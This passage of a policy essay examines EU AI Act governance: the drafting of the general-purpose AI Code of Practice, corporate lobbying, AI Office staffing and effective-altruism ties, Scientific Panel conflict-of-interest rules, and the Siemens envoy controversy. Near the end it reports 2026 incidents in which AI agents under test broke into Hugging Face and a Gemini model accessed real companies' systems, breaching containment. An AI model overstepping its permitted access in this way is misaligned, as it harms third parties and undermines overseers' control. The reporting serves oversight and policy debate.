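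The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, explained the legal reasoning in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The drafters now appeared to count a risk as systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities caused it. On this reading, discrimination is not a systemic risk of the most advanced models in particular, because even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate against women. Expert help with a biological weapon is such a risk because weaker models cannot give it.

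CDT called this interpretation too narrow and cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. The third draft clearly weakened the Code's treatment of discrimination. Privacy had never been on the compulsory list, although the second draft had obliged companies to consider it.

Eight of the people who had negotiated the Act also protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, and all three MEPs who had asked about the appointments. They argued that the drafters had merged two separate steps. The law first identifies the models that need extra supervision, by their capabilities or their reach. Once a model is identified, its provider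 must deal with all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, whether or not a weaker model would pose them too. They told Virkkunen that making the assessment of those risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and urged her to reject a Code that did so.

The negotiators knew what they had meant, but the wording they agreed on gives the drafters some support. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and only then mentions effects on fundamental rights. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The chairs defended a short list on practical grounds in the second draft, saying it would give companies an immediate starting point and let them add other risks as these became "more defined and actionable". But companies have little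 reason to add work they can avoid.

The final Code partly reversed this change. Every provider must still assess the four fixed risks. It must also use a structured process to identify others, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and privacy. The provider then decides which of these are systemic risks for its own model. It must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that no further work is necessary. Benifei was fairly satisfied. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports him as saying that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

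The charge of wrong priorities is therefore partly right about the text, which treats catastrophe more strictly than discrimination, but less convincing about the cause. The same thirteen people signed the first and third drafts, so their outlook alone cannot explain why addressing discrimination was compulsory in November and optional in March. The AI Office also had a say. It supplied the initial proposal and, in a note in the second draft, suggested moving parts of the risk list into its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for companies that did not sign. Fortune (2025) also reported Benifei's view that there was "pressure coming from the United States" and that it would be naive to think weaker rules could satisfy the Trump administration.

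### Companies, Washington and Meta's refusal

AI companies and their trade associations also complained that the drafts imposed too much work, made them open their models to outside evaluators and went beyond the Act. The first draft did add to the duties in Article 55. It included measures on independent expert assessment and whistleblower protection, and it asked companies to estimate when they would build models with dangerous capabilities. Any such code has to add detail, and outside evaluation is one way to make sure a company tests its model properly. But the Act does not require the evaluator to come from outside, so the companies could fairly dispute that measure.

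The chairs made some concessions. In the third draft, they dropped the numbered performance indicators that had accompanied each measure in the second, and they described their main work on the draft as streamlining and simplifying. The final Code still has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

In April 2025 the US government sent the Commission a letter criticising the draft. Bengio played down the conflict. According to Hersey (2025), in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, he advised his fellow drafters to treat the letter as suggestions for improvement, called the process "exemplary" and said he was "very proud" of the result. Bengio was defending his own work, but his reply was appropriate because the US government had criticised the draft rather than the people who wrote it.

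Meta refused to sign in July, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The refusal has limited practical effect because the Act still binds Meta. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the rules would remain controversial as many countries moved away from hard regulation of AI, but said that other governments could learn from them.

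A company could make all of these complaints about a code written by civil servants or by people unfamiliar with effective altruism. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* does name the movement, but it is about enforcement of the Act, not the drafting of the Code.

### The charge that companies had privileged access

Campaigners against corporate lobbying thought large technology companies had too much say in the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access* in spring 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the two groups concluded that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" and had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code.

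The AI Office's plan confirms that the companies had better access. Everyone who registered, nearly 1,000 participants at the start, could join the online meetings and send written comments, but model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. Zenner and Kutterer, who approved of the arrangement overall, predicted before the work began that the companies would "still dominate the drafting process". The office justified the workshops by saying that providers were the ones who would have to follow the Code, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. This was partly reasonable, because the chairs needed to know which tests were technically feasible, but the workshops also gave companies a chance to describe inconvenient tests as impossible.

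Criticism increased as the deadline approached. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. On 9 July, the day before publication, a cross-party group of MEPs including Benifei, Voss and van Sparrentak sent the Commission written questions about late changes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quotes them as deploring the "last-minute removal" of key areas such as public transparency, and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The MEPs blamed the Commission for allowing the changes.

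These late cuts are stronger evidence of company influence than the workshops are, because they moved the text in the direction companies wanted. They do not show who asked for each cut. They also fit poorly with the idea that safety-minded experts controlled the Code, since people worried about catastrophe generally want public transparency and strict risk assessment.

Benifei nevertheless preferred the weakened Code to none. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that he and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafters but called on every provider to sign. Benifei argued that the companies had no excuse for ignoring a text in which they had won "important concessions".

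Most of the large Western developers, including Amazon and OpenAI, signed the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, despite their lobbying in 2023. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which the three risk groups drafted, and called the Code's approach to copyright an overreach.

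## Safety-focused staff, contractors and panel members at the AI Office, 2025–2026

In March 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in a comment for MLex, a regulatory news service, that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. These officials would apply the rules on general-purpose AI, which the Commission could not enforce until four months later. Bertuzzi described the movement as competing with a human-rights tradition of AI ethics over which risks should come first, and said that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence.

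This claim is more serious than the complaints about the Code's chairs, who wrote a voluntary text and then left, because officials can demand a company's documents and test its models. How serious it is depends on how many officials have links to the movement and what kind of links they are. An official who once went to an EA conference has less at stake than one who hopes to return to an employer that the movement funds. Bertuzzi said only that the agenda "could" influence how the office regulates companies.

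### The safety unit and its recruits

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these figures when the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She added that most staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This does not answer Bertuzzi, because a cybersecurity specialist can also belong to the effective altruism movement.

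The unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). His career began long before AI safety was a profession. The vacancy may have given the unit's first recruits more say over its priorities.

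Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names three of those early recruits. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British government's AI Security Institute. The article doesn't link any of them to effective altruism.

The unit was hard to fill, according to the same article. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies pay some technical staff millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so many months that some candidates accept other jobs first. These conditions probably affect who applies, because a researcher who gives up most of a possible salary to work on AI safety in Brussels is likely to think the danger is serious. The unit could therefore fill with people worried about AI even if nobody in the Commission favoured effective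 altruism.

Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, and it quotes the institute's Risto Uuk calling for more staff. Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP, had also argued for more staff, with at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

### Encouragement, fellowships and contracts

In early 2024, before the AI Office opened, anonymous career advice circulated among some people in the effective altruism movement. It rated the office the largest opportunity for impact in EU AI policy and urged readers to apply and encourage talented friends to do the same. The author hoped that recruits would steer most of the office's resources towards the most severe risks and the largest companies.

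This is evidence of intent and makes Bertuzzi's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show how many readers applied or were accepted. Applicants also had to pass the Commission's own selection, and many professional networks tell their members about public-sector jobs.

Fellowships are another route into government. The best-documented case in the European criticism comes from the United States, where a technology fellowship run by Coefficient Giving placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows how a funder can pay for expertise that a legislator then relies on, but it is weak evidence about the AI Office, where the EU pays officials' salaries.

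In late 2025 the Commission also contracted three organisations to provide the AI Office with expertise: METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether AI models could become dangerous; EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests them; and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. According to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, they will build tools and help officials spot signs that a model could escape human control. METR's head, Beth Barnes, has told a podcast audience to "freak out" and put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% or more.

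The Commission therefore pays people who are openly alarmed about AI. It could hardly avoid this, since loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, and few organisations know how to test for it. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so critics could object to its ties to AI companies as easily as to its ties to people who fear those companies.

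### How the Commission chose the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk and advises on which models need extra supervision and how to test them. Its independence rules are the most detailed in this dispute. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to be independent from AI companies and to have a doctorate or equivalent experience.

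At least four-fifths of the members had to be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries would get between one and three members if it had a suitable candidate. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments had insisted on the quotas. He doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate. Every EU country got a member. Of the 60 members, 49 count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum.

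The quotas limit any single network's influence on the panel, because a group concentrated in Oxford, London and Berkeley cannot easily supply a qualified person from each of 27 countries. But the list of qualifying expertise favours such a group. Its eight headings include cyber offence, the security of AI companies, and "emergent" risks such as deceptive behaviour by models. Discrimination and fundamental rights appear only as examples under broader headings. The Future of Life Institute had asked in 2024 for expertise in safety engineering and systemic risk, though its proposed list also included fundamental rights.

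The table shows how the panel's rules and its public declaration form treat ties to AI companies and to nonprofits such as foundations.

| Tie | AI company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or contract | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Research support in the past five years | Must declare | Must declare |
| Unpaid post in the past five years | Must declare | Must declare |
| Significant shareholding | Must declare | Not applicable |

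The question on research support covers money paid to the expert's institution as well as to the expert, resolving an ambiguity in the process for choosing the Code's chairs about whether a grant to an employer counted. Marta, the biologist in the invented example, could join the panel but would have to declare Coefficient Giving's support for her students. She could not join if she were testing chatbots under a contract with OpenAI.

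Read literally, the form covers paid work for businesses and commercially funded organisations, and unpaid posts anywhere, but not a salaried job at a nonprofit funded by donations. This gap looks like a drafting error, and its effect is small because the Commission also publishes members' CVs and a final question covers anything else that might undermine independence. The Commission asks search engines not to list the declarations, so readers have to know where to find them.

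Officials can reject a candidate who declares an interest, or appoint them and keep them out of certain discussions and votes. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and, after consulting the chair, picks the members who draft each opinion. Those few members are therefore a better guide to the panel's advice than the full list of sixty.

### Who sits on the panel

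The European Commission says most of the panel's 60 members work in academia and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. If each member is counted once, by main employer, at most 29 work outside academia, and only some of those work for AI safety nonprofits.

Counting by employer classes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald simply as academics, even though each led a group that wrote the Code's measures on catastrophic risk. Four of the Code's thirteen leaders joined the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung of the research centre GovAI, and Céline Castets-Renard, who worked on transparency and copyright. They now advise the office on how to apply a text they helped to write. They know what each measure was for, but they could also be slow to admit that a measure has failed.

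The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, two more members work there and another two, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to. Five of the panel's 60 members have therefore worked at one research centre, which illustrates how small the field is. ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, has ten affiliates on the panel, so the safety community is not the only one well represented.

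Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US organisation dedicated to AI safety. In its announcement, CAIS wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" its own objective of turning safety research into governance. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Mazeika does not represent CAIS and cannot send a colleague in his place. A member's employer can still hope to benefit, as a university could.

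### The case that catastrophe displaces present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, has made the fullest European statement of this objection. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to a method of setting priorities that it attributes to effective altruism and longtermism.

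The method multiplies the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. If that number includes everyone who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. An algorithm rejecting a job applicant because of her sex would always count for less, even if that harm were certain. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are personal judgements gathered in surveys, unlike the observed frequencies of a tossed coin. They also argue that the method gives more weight to dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. Rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a global threat. Loi and colleagues think this route to collapse is comparably plausible but gets far less attention.

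The argument works well against anyone whose case relies on trillions of future people, but Barnes's does not. She has said that the stakes are very high "even if you only care about current humans", and a 1% chance of killing eight billion people does amount to 80 million expected deaths. The objection to the probability still holds, since nobody has a reliable way to choose between 1% and 0.01%. But officials have to act on some estimate, and ignoring the risk amounts to setting the probability close to zero.

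Loi and colleagues also say that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their business models or their investors' returns. This fits poorly with what happened in Brussels, where companies lobbied hard against duties on systemic risk that now carry fines.

The evidence is mixed on whether attention to catastrophe has displaced other concerns at the AI Office. The contracts on loss of control and the panel's list of expertise support the critics' view that it has. But the office is also working with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights on a template for the rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI must carry out, although those duties do not apply until December 2027. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times attributed the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness. The delay affects rules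 on uses such as hiring and welfare benefits, so economic pressure seems to have caused the largest recent setback for people worried about present harms.

Defenders of the panel can also point to the Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies, academics and civil society that the Commission appointed on the same day, 1 June 2026. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent role in it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November the forum elected Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as co-chairs. CDT had criticised the Code's drafters for making the assessment of discrimination risks optional, so a leading critic now has a formal position. The forum is only a partial counterweight, because the law gives the panel, not the forum, the power to issue formal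 alerts about dangerous models.

Zenner replies that the work needs specialists. He complained that earlier European expert groups were made up of generalists far from the technology, and he wanted people with direct experience of finding dangerous capabilities in models. His argument is strong for biological weapons or cyberattacks but weaker for deciding how much attention each risk deserves, since someone who can measure a model's hacking skill has no special authority on whether hacking matters more than discrimination.

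### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and in September Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can still monitor the newest models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether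 the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

This is the clearest example so far of the panel's influence on enforcement. Any regulator could reasonably have asked the same questions, whatever its views on human extinction, because one company's software had broken into another company's computers. The legal position is less clear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Maarten Herbosch, a panel member, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

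The incidents weaken the claim that loss of control is only hypothetical. They do not prove right the predictions of extinction, which is a far larger harm than unauthorised access to computers, and they give no reason to spend less on discrimination. They did change the politics, as Voss's comments showed. He had resisted broad rules on AI in 2023 and questioned the choice of the Code's chairs, but in the autumn he told Politico that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. At its November meeting the panel scoped work on loss of control, cyber risk, weapons, evaluations, and manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, so the incidents have not narrowed its agenda to one subject.

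### The industrial AI envoy and the question of one standard

The Commission barred employees of AI providers from the panel while giving a different advisory post to Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens. He became special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026, weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules, according to *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026). Forty-one centre-left MEPs raised concerns.

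Four watchdogs, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment as AI envoy. Their letter, published by The Good Lobby as *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites a rule that commissioners must ensure a special adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. Besides chairing Siemens, Snabe sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres.

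The Commission replied that it had put safeguards in place. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that Snabe would suspend his seats on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the AI software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027. He would keep the Siemens chair but attend fewer meetings. *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission refused to release documents from its assessment of his conflicts of interest, citing privacy. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September.

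Snabe, who chairs one of Europe's largest industrial companies, would probably have failed the panel's test. There is a case for treating the posts differently, because an envoy who promotes industrial AI needs contacts in industry, while a panel member helps to police it. But that does not justify keeping the Commission's assessment of Snabe secret when a panel member must publish a five-year-old research grant.

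In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest on the panel instead of managing them. They were writing about money from AI companies. If the same rule applied to philanthropy, it would exclude many of the researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities, since foundations pay for much of that work. Zenner would accept ties to industry as long as enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. That approach could also cover foundation grants.

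It makes sense to bar company employees but not grant recipients. A provider pays any fine and the cost of any new test, so its employee's advice can directly affect its profits. A foundation usually gains nothing financially from a stricter rule, but it can still reward a point of view, and a researcher whose next grant depends on AI being dangerous has a motive to find danger. A fair standard would require both kinds of tie to be public, keep members out of any decision on which their funder has lobbied, and ban outright only employees of the companies under supervision.

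This division assumes that philanthropic money and company money are separate. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If so, a grant may indirectly involve a commercial interest. On the panel's form, experts disclose who supported their research but not what those supporters own, so a grant from a donor with a large stake in Anthropic looks the same as one from a donor with no AI shares.
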